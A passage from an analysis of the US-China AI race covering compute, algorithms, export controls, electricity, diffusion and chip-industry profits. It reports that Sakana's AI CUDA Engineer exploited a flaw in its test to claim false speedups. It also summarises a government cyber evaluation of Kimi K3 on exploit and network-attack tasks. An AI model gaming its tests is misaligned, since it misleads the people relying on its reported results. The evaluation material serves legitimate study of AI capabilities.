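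METR's own figures partly support this, since the acceleration fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist could not, and it accepts that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. Its estimate of the overall acceleration seems sound, but AI's share is much less certain.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has since published data on the sources of the company's progress in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), an article about how developers might limit the speed of AI progress. He writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. In *backslashN's Shortform*, LessWrong user backslashN (2026) reports that Anthropic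 confirmed that this includes later-stage training. The claim covers only "most" models, so the company's largest may have used more.

Some of the improvement came without better pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 12 points lower. Barnett, Gundlach and colleagues, and Patel and Han all studied pretraining, so their results provide little evidence about what has recently been a major source of progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. But reasoning models also need far more compute to run, so a country with plenty of chips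 has an advantage here too.

Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Even if a company's released models were fairly cheap to train, it may have learned how to train them from experiments that cost much more.

### Whether AI researchers can do without more experiments

Much depends on what happens when research labour becomes abundant and compute for experiments does not. Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If research labour L and experiment compute K both start at 1 and matter equally, a standard formula for the rate of progress is

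P = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Suppose AI multiplies research labour by 100 and compute for experiments stays the same. The table shows how much faster research would go.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Rate of progress |
|---|---|
| 0 (labour cannot replace experiments) | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 30 |

At the low values a hundredfold increase in labour achieves almost nothing without more chips, and at the high values it transforms the field.

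In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They got about 2.6 when they counted all research compute alike, and about zero when they measured it relative to the size of frontier models, on the assumption that useful experiments have to grow as models do. Four companies over ten years provide too little data to settle which estimate is right, and all of it comes from before AI did much of the research.

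The disagreement is again about scale dependence. Thousands of AI researchers could make rapid progress on a modest number of chips if small experiments reliably predict what will work on large models. But if the most valuable methods prove useful only at large scale, the researchers would have to wait for more chips.

Evidence is growing that labour can replace some compute. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that in one Anthropic test, AI agents using about $18,000 of compute closed 97% of the performance gap in a research problem, while two people closed 23%. AI agents are especially well suited to problems with a clear score, which many research decisions lack. But Patel and Han, following a suggestion by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, note that automated researchers could improve data selection by trial and error.

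Productivity figures for human researchers are harder to interpret. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding had been half of their work, and the other half could not be sped up or replaced with code, even instant coding could only have doubled their output. Kwa (2026), of METR, infers that they found ways to substitute code for other work, and that coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. This inference assumes that a line of code is as valuable as before, and colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion. In a METR survey from May 2026, participants estimated that the value of their own work had increased by a factor of 1.4 to 2. None of these figures measures how much faster a laboratory's research advances, because a researcher who works twice as fast may still have to wait for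 the same experiments.

Davidson considers what would happen if AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips. The outcome depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows relative to research effort, a ratio called r. Suppose each doubling of cumulative research makes software 2^r times as efficient, and the same chips can then run 2^r times as many AI researchers. If r is 1.2, each doubling of research takes 13% less time than the one before, and progress accelerates without new hardware. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before, and the acceleration dies away.

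Scale dependence can make r look larger than it is, because past gains came partly from applying new methods to ever larger training runs. Davidson shows how a company could correct for this, again with invented numbers. The company's 2026 model used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match it, a 3.3-fold gain. To correct for scale, the company trains a model with its 2026 methods on the 2025 budget of 10²⁵ FLOP. The 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, so the corrected gain is only 2.5-fold.

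In the example, this kind of correction would reduce r by about a quarter, enough to take it from 1.2 to 0.9 and turn acceleration into a slowdown, though Davidson considers such a correction small. Only the companies have the data to do the calculation properly, and Davidson urges them to publish it.

Whichever side of this dispute is right, a laboratory with a growing stock of chips will improve its methods faster, unless something other than a shortage of compute holds it back. It can use the chips to run AI researchers if their labour can replace experiments, or to run the experiments themselves if not. According to The Decoder, people's capacity to review code had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. A government that wants to restrain algorithms could require laboratories to keep this kind of human review to slow research, although they have a strong incentive to automate it.

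### From AI models back to chips

The effect of algorithms on chips is easier to measure than the effect of chips on algorithms and, so far, much smaller. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which language models propose changes to a computer program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. Google applied the system to several layers of its own computing.

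One program that AlphaEvolve produced assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres, and recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources, which would otherwise sit idle. Another made an important calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit for an upcoming Google AI processor, and chip designers adopted the simpler circuit after checking it.

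These are real savings for a company that spends tens of billions of dollars on data centres. But worldwide sales of AI computing power have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and if Google's capacity grew at that rate, it would expand by 0.7% in three days. The 1% cut in training time equals about three days of algorithmic progress at threefold a year. The engineers' time saved may matter more, since AlphaEvolve reduced work on some calculations from weeks to days.

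Claims of much larger gains need checking. In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer had made some programs for Nvidia chips 10 to 100 times faster. Outside users soon found that the system had exploited a flaw in the test, and Sakana acknowledged the mistake. AI is well suited to writing chip software because a computer can score the results automatically, but a model that optimises the score may not produce a faster program.

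Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* (2024) reports that AlphaChip, an AI system, helped arrange the components on three generations of Google's processors. Other specialists have disputed whether the original version did better than established design software. AlphaChip is a specialised system, separate from the language models at the centre of the AI race, so its success would not show that a chip designer needs a frontier model.

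Improvements to hardware also take longer to arrive. A company can install a faster program on its existing processors within days, but a better circuit has to wait for the next generation of chips. The gains from AlphaEvolve came from Gemini models that newer ones have long since overtaken, so a country that paused frontier model development today would keep the benefits of designing chips with existing models. It would lose more if future models could design whole processors or solve the manufacturing problems that limit supply. Chip and equipment makers in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would then have strong reason to want access to the best models, wherever they were trained.

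## Whether leads in chips, energy or algorithms last longer

Gruetzemacher and Harter favour racing on hardware because they expect a hardware lead to last longer than a lead in algorithms. The simplest way to test this is to measure each lead by how long the country behind would need to reach the leader's current position. China is ahead of the United States in electricity, but according to figures from 2026, it is between four and nine months behind in models and about two years behind in the size of its data centres.

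### How new methods reach competitors

Many methods spread because their inventors publish them. DeepSeek developed a way to reduce the computation needed for attention, the step in which a model relates the parts of a text to one another. Its competitor Z.ai has adopted the method, according to Brookings. American companies now share much less of their best research, while Chinese laboratories still release detailed technical reports, so Americans can probably learn more from Chinese publications than Chinese researchers can from American ones.

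Other developers can learn more from an open-weight model than from a paper, because they can examine the model's design, retrain it and generate as much output from it as their hardware allows. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the commission that advises Congress on economic and security relations with China, describes a Chinese AI industry organised around open development and rapid deployment.

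Researchers who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them, including which ideas failed. California, where most leading American laboratories are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Job changes spread methods less easily across borders, but can spread them widely within China. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American frontier companies with dozens of capable Chinese ones. An American company can be well ahead of DeepSeek but still be caught by Moonshot.

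Distillation works even when a company publishes nothing, because a developer can open many accounts with a rival's service and collect the answers it needs. Anthropic has accused several Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this on a large scale, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have documented similar campaigns. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes the American response, including a White House memorandum, bills in both houses of Congress and a joint effort by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It objects that distillation is a widely accepted technique in the industry.

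Kyle Chan of Brookings told a House committee in April 2026 that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent, and that Chinese laboratories have made real innovations of their own. If Chan is right, a successful crackdown on distillation would widen the gap without making it permanent.

Theft could close the gap in one step. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fit on a single large hard drive at one byte each. A thief who copied a file like that from an American company would have the finished model, but might not have the knowledge to build the next one.

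A government can restrict publication and guard against theft, but even perfect secrecy would not stop competitors from rediscovering an algorithm. Once they know that something is possible, they can concentrate on finding out how. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 and revealed little about its training. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1 and published the method behind it.

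### How far behind Chinese models are

Every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, according to Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

The size of these gaps depends on how analysts measure them, because results jump when new models are released. They can compare the trailing country's model with the leading country's model that scores just above or just below it, or fit a smooth trend to each country's results. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers smooth trends because the other two methods either overestimate or underestimate the gap.

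On Epoch AI's scale, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.3 in July 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 144.0 four months earlier, and OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8 a little over three months earlier, so Alibaba was three to four months behind. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored only 144.6 in December, when o3 was more than seven months old. Judged by Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, the gap had roughly doubled because Chinese scores had barely moved. However, the differences between these scores are smaller than the margins of error.

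The gap narrowed in the first ten months of 2026. Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). OpenAI's and Google's flagship models scored 53, and only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than Kimi, with 58.

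But by mid-November, Artificial Analysis had scored Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 at 65, and the American lead had grown from three points to ten in about four weeks. Later that month, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls, China's still-maturing chip industry and the crackdown on distillation.

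Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look smaller. Stanford University's AI Index, quoted in Business Today (2026), reported that the gap "has effectively closed", since Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7% in March. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3% in October. A percentage means little unless one knows how fast scores are rising. If the leader's score improves by 3% every six months, a rival that is 3% behind is six months behind.

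China's best models have also become more expensive to run. Kimi K3 has nearly three times as many parameters as the K2 models before it, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), and Moonshot raised its price per million output tokens (fragments of text) from $4 to $15. An average test task cost $0.94 on Kimi K3 and $1.04 on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but $0.04 on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Moonshot seems to have approached the frontier partly by using more compute, which China is short of.

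Chinese executives have been less confident than the scores suggest. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) reports that in January 2026, executives from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu said China had only a slim chance of catching up and blamed American chip controls. One analyst suspected they were lobbying Beijing to let them buy better chips from abroad.

### A larger gap in hacking

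Models with similar overall scores can still differ greatly in a particular skill. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested how well Kimi K3 could carry out cyberattacks. They found that it performed well below the best American models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

ExploitBench tests models on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model tries to turn each flaw into a working attack and earns partial credit for progress. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of the previous best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which scored 24%. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. The best American models achieved this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none.

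The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models had done so six and seven times in ten.

The assessment was preliminary, and the two institutes could run only some of their usual tests on Kimi K3. They had also switched off safeguards that are present in the public versions of the American models. The simulated network had no defenders, so a single success shows only that Kimi K3 can break into a small, poorly protected system. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not prevent it from attempting this. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) concludes that the gap is real but narrowing.

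Earlier open-weight models give a rough estimate of the gap in months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on short tasks as an Anthropic model from four months earlier, and matched one from nearly seven months earlier on simulated networks. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. But AISI measured some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and warned that its results did not show whether open-weight models would soon match those two models.

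The Decoder suggests distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness. This is plausible because companies try to stop their public models from writing attacks, which leaves fewer examples for a rival to copy. If that is the reason, a lead lasts longer in skills that a company withholds from customers than in skills it sells.

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, cannot settle the question because the company deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working attacks before releasing its weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A poor result would partly reflect that decision.

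### How long the lead in computing capacity has lasted

In April 2025, the date of the latest national figures, the United States had about five times as much AI compute as China. American companies were outspending Chinese ones on data centres by about ten to one, so the ratio has probably grown. For example, if a country with five units of compute adds ten while a country with one unit adds one, the ratio rises from 5 to 7.5. Later spending plans also suggest a growing ratio. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, while Alibaba planned to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years.

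In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The record for a single site has been doubling about every seven months, so this roughly 14-fold difference puts Horinger about 27 months behind, several times the usual gap between Chinese and American models.

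This comparison covers only two sites, and China could link several smaller ones for some kinds of work. But the sizes of the sites reflect China's shortage of chips. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, and Cambricon, another Chinese designer, planned to deliver 500,000 chips. Together, that is about a fifth of the 6 million Blackwells Nvidia had recently shipped in a year, and each Chinese chip does less work.

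Huawei partly makes up for weaker chips by connecting hundreds of them into one system, which uses more electricity. Its Ascend 950PR is also easier to use than earlier Huawei chips because it is more compatible with Nvidia's CUDA software. According to TechNode, DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. That shows the chips can serve customers at scale, but it doesn't show that China has enough of them to train a frontier model.

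A lead in chips lasts only if the leader keeps buying new ones. If a country's computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, about the rate at which worldwide sales have been growing, 60% of it is always less than a year old. The ability to make good chips in large numbers does last, but much of it is in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands.

Chinese factories cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so they print the finest circuits in several passes on older equipment, which raises costs and produces more defective chips. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet machine, but commercial use is probably years away. The Dutch lead in lithography may therefore outlast all the others.

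### What export controls have done

American controls began to affect Chinese AI chips during the first Trump administration, which stopped TSMC from making chips for Huawei and kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China. In October 2022, the Biden administration imposed controls on both AI chips and chipmaking tools, and it tightened them a year later. The second Trump administration has since approved exports of Nvidia's H200, which is two generations behind the company's latest chip, Rubin.

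By June 2026, however, Beijing had not officially allowed companies to import the H200, according to Egypt Independent. It had to weigh the immediate need for better chips against its aim of building its own chip industry. Chinese developers could not simply switch to local suppliers. "Their problem is they can't get the volume," said Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consulting firm Albright Stonebridge.

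Alexander cited an Institute for Progress forecast that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without chip smuggling, ten times as much with smuggling, and about twice as much with large American chip sales to China. Those sales had not begun by the middle of the year.

The planned output of Huawei and Cambricon allows a rough check on the other two figures. If each of their chips did half as much work as a Blackwell, Nvidia's shipments in the year to the third quarter of 2025 would provide about ten times as much computing power as that planned output. If each did a quarter as much, the ratio would be 19. Both results fall within the forecast's range of ten to 31. The check is rough because Nvidia's figure is for an earlier year and includes sales outside the United States. The comparison also omits chips designed by Google and Amazon, and those that Chinese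 companies smuggle in or rent abroad.

The forecast also shows that the American lead is vulnerable to policy changes. Approving large chip sales to China could shrink the lead within a year, even if China made no technical progress, and American policy on such sales has changed with each recent administration.

Chan argues that the export controls slowed Chinese AI at first but also pushed China into a national effort to make its own chips and chipmaking equipment, which may weaken the American position later. Before 2023, Nvidia alone supplied at least 90% of China's AI chips. In 2025, Chinese companies supplied nearly 41%. This is weaker evidence of progress than it looks, because a local supplier's share rises when a foreign one cannot sell, even if the local supplier makes no more chips.

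SMIC, Hua Hong and factories linked to Huawei aim to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within one to two years, Brookings reports, citing Nikkei. If they do it in one year, China will gain ground, because worldwide sales of AI computing power have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If they take two years, world sales will have grown slightly more than sixfold at that rate, and China will fall a little further behind unless its chips improve faster than Nvidia's. Two years seems more likely, because the Chinese manufacturers still have trouble making advanced chips in volume.

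Rhodium Group expects China's ability to compete on compute to depend on whether it can build a fully self-sufficient chip supply chain. Until it does, Chinese developers will rely partly on workarounds that Washington could restrict further.

### Why China's electricity has not closed the gap

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. In 2025, it built over 540 gigawatts of new generating capacity, about ten times as much as the United States did. Over four years, it added as much capacity as the entire American grid has.

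Solar panels and wind turbines made up about 80% of the capacity China added in 2025, and they run at full power only part of the time, so average output will be well below capacity. If they averaged 20% of their maximum output and the other new plants averaged 50%, the year's additions would supply about 140 gigawatts on average, or more than 1,200 terawatt-hours a year. The International Energy Agency expects all American data centres to use 426 terawatt-hours in 2030.

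In the United States, a data centre may have to wait for permits, a grid connection, transformers or high-voltage lines even if a power station somewhere has electricity to spare. Chan recommends faster permitting and more staff to process connection requests. This would help, but the equipment would still take time to make. American developers could also build in countries with plenty of power, and the United Arab Emirates has been courting them. Brookings thinks developers will be reluctant to move much of their training abroad, partly because of copyright lawsuits and rules on where data can be stored.

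China's lead in energy looks at least as durable as the American lead in chips, since power stations last for decades and the institutions that build them change slowly. But China does not yet have enough chips to make full use of that lead for AI, so more power stations would make little difference to how much AI it can run. Huawei and Cambricon planned to make 1.25 million chips in 2026. Even if each chip and the equipment around it needed three kilowatts, about twice the figure for Colossus 1, they would need 3.75 gigawatts in total, which is less than 1% of the capacity China added in 2025.

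The balance could change quickly if China learned to make far more chips, because it would already have the electricity to run them. China could then install chips as fast as it made them, while American companies left some of theirs idle for lack of power. China's energy lead therefore makes a lasting American lead in chips more important.

### How long a tenfold lead in compute lasts

Better methods wear down a lead in compute, because they let a country with fewer chips train a model that once required many more. Suppose a model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today and a rival can afford only a tenth of that. If the compute needed to reach the same ability falls by a factor of r each year, the rival can match the model after t years, where

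r^t = 10, which gives t = ln 10 / ln r

The next table gives the answer for four estimates of r. The last column assumes that the rival's compute also grows 2.5-fold a year.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until a rival with a tenth of the compute can match today's model | Years if the rival's compute also grows |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 16-fold | 0.8 | 0.6 |
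| 60-fold | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The threefold rate covers only pretraining, up to 2023, and is based on how well models predict text. The sixfold rate, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), is based on models' results on about 40 tests, so it also reflects later-stage training.

Most tests are useful only for a short time, because early models fail nearly every question and later ones answer nearly all of them correctly. Ho and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that gives each AI model an ability score and each test a difficulty score, so they could compare about 200 models even when the models had not taken the same tests. They then estimated how much of the improvement at the frontier came from using more compute and attributed the rest to better software. Reducing ability to a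 single number is a simplification, and some developers may have tuned their models to do well on the tests.

The two highest rates, a median of 16-fold a year across score levels and a weighted average of nearly 60-fold, come from tracking the cheapest model to reach each score between 2023 and 2025. Rates at individual score levels ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold, so neither figure is reliable.

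This method measures how fast followers catch up, including what they gain from distilling better models and from knowing what is possible. The higher rates are therefore more useful than the lower ones for estimating how soon a rival can catch up, but they would fall if the leader blocked distillation or stopped revealing what was possible. The method also treats reasoning models as needing little compute, even though they need more compute to run.

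The rival would still be behind at the end of these periods, because the leader would have advanced too. If both countries have the same methods and their compute grows at the same rate, the rival stays behind by the number of years in the last column. The 16-fold row gives about seven months, the same as the average gap Epoch AI measured between American and Chinese models. This may be a coincidence, since a fivefold lead in compute would give about five months at the same rate.

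The calculation also assumes that a national lead in compute is equally large in the biggest training runs. The rival could narrow the gap in those runs by concentrating its chips in one laboratory, or widen it by dividing them among dozens, as China does. The lead would last longer because methods that work best on large models would help the rival less, and because the rival would have fewer chips for experiments and so find fewer methods of its own.

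A rival with a tenth of the leader's chips would have far less capacity to deploy AI, even if it matched the leader's current model, unless its models needed much less computing power to run.

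## What chips and power are worth to a country without the best models

Some analysts think a country can gain most of AI's benefits without the best models, as long as it gets good ones into wide use. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has developed the fullest version of this view.

### The case for wide use

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding argues that a country rises by spreading general-purpose technologies through its whole economy. These technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer, keep improving and have uses in almost every industry. Spreading them takes decades and depends on schools and technical associations that give large numbers of people the necessary engineering skills. On the standard account, a country rises instead by dominating the new industries that such a technology creates. Ding tests both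 accounts on Britain's rise in the first industrial revolution, America's overtaking of Britain before the First World War, and Japan's challenge to the United States in the late twentieth century.

Japan's experience weakens the case for racing mainly on chips. Japan became a leading maker of memory chips and consumer electronics in the 1980s but never overtook the United States, which put computers to wider use.

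In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), Ding applies the theory to AI and argues that Washington is training for a sprint when it faces a "diffusion marathon". Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) also treats deployment at scale as the real source of power, and suggests that China may already be years ahead in it. But a 2023 paper by Ding found that China was far from being a scientific and technological superpower after accounting for its ability to spread inventions.

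Wide use of AI is now official Chinese policy. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) calls for smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. Rhodium Group considers these targets vague and hard to quantify. For example, a phone with a built-in assistant might count towards the 90% without changing how its owner works. A follow-up plan for manufacturing, translated in CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, calls for selecting 1,000 benchmark companies. The State Council also wants new model designs and better domestic chips, so China is still pursuing invention as well as wide use.

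It is hard to tell how far AI has spread in China. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) reports that over 30% of the country's larger manufacturers have adopted it. Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026) gives an official count of 602 million generative AI users in December 2025. But CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* quotes a Microsoft estimate that 15.4% of working-age people in China used AI in November 2025, compared with 26.3% in the United States. That implies about 150 million Chinese users, a quarter of the official count. The two figures are presumably based on different definitions of a user.

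Much of the use is also light. According to TechNode's *China's AI-native apps reach 499 million monthly active users* (2026), the average user opened these apps 93 times a month for 183 minutes in total, or about two minutes each time. Such use is probably closer to web search than to the reorganisation of factories that followed electricity.

The main objection is that a much stronger model may do work that no number of weaker ones can. Asia Times writes that adoption matters, but "the something still has to be invented." In *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, Webster (2025) calls people "sprinters" if they expect the first country with AGI to keep its lead for good. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* gives the familiar reply that the race has no finish line.

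Ding's history can't settle this, because it covers three industrial revolutions whose technologies could not do research, while AI models already help to build their successors. His theory is still a good guide to the ordinary economic benefits of AI, which depend on millions of firms changing how they work.

### Counting the work that chips can do

A simple equation shows what a country gets from its chips:

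tasks done = chips × tasks per chip-hour × hours

Doubling a model's efficiency increases output as much as doubling the number of chips. Suppose a country has 100,000 chips that each complete 30 tasks an hour for 20 hours a day, or 60 million tasks a day in total. If a rival's model needs half as much computing for each task, the rival can do the same work with 50,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the figure for Colossus 1, it would need 70 megawatts of power instead of 140.

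Algorithms have probably contributed more than chips to this kind of growth. Webster notes that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year over the long run, which would cut costs by a factor of only 1.7 in 23 months. The remaining factor of about 170 must have come from smaller and better models, better software and perhaps thinner profit margins. A government that counted only chips and megawatts would have missed most of the fall in cost.

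A country doesn't have to make AI models more efficient itself, since it can download an efficient open-weight model. But everyone else can download the same model, which limits how far efficiency can make up for a shortage of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, while Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71%. To do as much work as those five, Chinese companies would need models that used about a fourteenth as much computing per task.

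For some work, an efficient model may make up for having fewer chips. On one set of tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost about a twenty-sixth as much per task as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, although price is only a rough guide to how much computing a model uses, and DeepSeek's model is weaker. However, DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so American companies can run them too, and they gain more capacity because they have far more chips than Chinese companies.

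### Tasks that only the best models can do

The equation assumes that the model can do the task, and a cheap model can do much routine work. In *AgentFloor* (2026), a small open-weight model from Google matched OpenAI's GPT-5 on 30 tasks that involved using software tools. Both completed about 60%. The small model cost about a fifteenth as much per completed task when run on a desktop computer, and a third as much on a rented H100. GPT-5 was no longer a frontier model by then, but a year earlier it would have been good enough for many offices.

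However, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compares three frontier models with five cheaper ones and finds that the better models are most worth their price on medium-to-hard tasks. *PLE* (2026) tests models on 85 engineering problems. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 50% at $17.18 per problem, while open-weight models that cost less than $0.20 per problem scored under 7%.

A cheap model could make more than 85 attempts at a problem for the price of one attempt by Claude. Whether the extra attempts help depends on how well someone can check the answers. Suppose a strong model gets a problem right 60% of the time and a weak one 5%. With a perfect check, the weak model needs 20 attempts on average to get a right answer, and the strong one needs 1.7. The weak model needs 12 times as many attempts, but it is still cheaper if each attempt costs a fifteenth as much.

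Now suppose the check accepts every right answer but also lets through a share q of the wrong ones. If the model is right with probability p, the share of accepted answers that are right is

p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

With q at 10%, only 34% of the weak model's accepted answers are right, compared with 94% of the strong model's. The number of attempts does not appear in the formula, so buying more chips cannot raise the 34%. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) makes this argument and supports it with experiments on programming problems. Because the tests used to check answers missed some errors, no number of attempts would let a weak model match the first attempt of a sufficiently strong one. The best number of attempts was often below ten.

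Better ways to check models' answers would therefore help a country that has many chips and mediocre models. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) reports that, with perfect checking, a model with 8 billion parameters could match one with 70 billion on mathematics problems. Mathematical proofs suit this approach because a computer can check every step. Bridge designs and medical treatments are much harder to check.

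Even perfect checking doesn't help if the model never finds a right answer. Kimi K3 never found one when it tried to take full control through flaws in the Chrome browser. More chips might have brought a few successes, but a defender would be unwise to count on that. So the equation works well for customer service and routine coding, but badly for the tasks that matter most to a country's security.

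### Who earns the money

Nvidia made a net profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in the three months to late October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Nvidia reported that data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of the revenue. The table compares that quarter with the 2025 annual results of three of the companies that AI chips depend on.

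| Company | What it supplies | Period | Revenue | Net profit | Profit as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (United States) | Chip designs | Three months to October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $65.3 billion | 56% |
| TSMC (Taiwan) | Chip manufacturing | 2025 | $122 billion | $55 billion | 45% |
| SK Hynix (South Korea) | Memory | 2025 | 97 trillion won | 43 trillion won | 44% |
| ASML (Netherlands) | Lithography machines | 2025 | €32.7 billion | €9.6 billion | 29% |

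The older figures probably understate what the suppliers earned in 2026, when Nvidia's revenue doubled. Even so, Nvidia made more profit in one quarter than TSMC did in all of 2025. Nvidia's gross margin that quarter, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of its products, was 74.8%, so all its suppliers together received at most about $29 billion for the products it sold. Owning a factory that nobody can replace is very profitable, but most of the money from AI chips goes to Nvidia, the American company that designs them.

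Model developers have much smaller revenues but are growing faster. Anthropic's annualised revenue, its current sales projected over a full year, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May. That is about $11 billion a quarter, a sixth of Nvidia's profit in a later quarter. Anthropic was expected to spend about $6 billion on compute in the second quarter, so more than half of its revenue would go to the companies that supply its chips and data centres. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

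Hardware seems to pay better than models for now, but Nvidia's revenue doubled in a year, while Anthropic's more than tripled in three months. If developers keep growing like that and their computing costs rise more slowly, more of the profit will move to them. Giving models away is a poor way to share in that profit. Brookings notes that American developers earn far more from their closed models than Chinese developers do from open ones.

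A country with chips but no frontier model can find plenty of use for them, because demand also comes from outside the leading AI developers. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 (OpenAI alone used 10–15%). The rest probably served smaller developers, open-weight models, and systems that recommend videos and advertisements or generate images. The country can also rent out its chips, and rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026.

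That independence may not last. In Epoch AI's illustration, the two largest developers start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year, while the world total triples. They would hold 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. A country that had built data centres to rent out would then have very few potential customers.

### Countries that make the hardware

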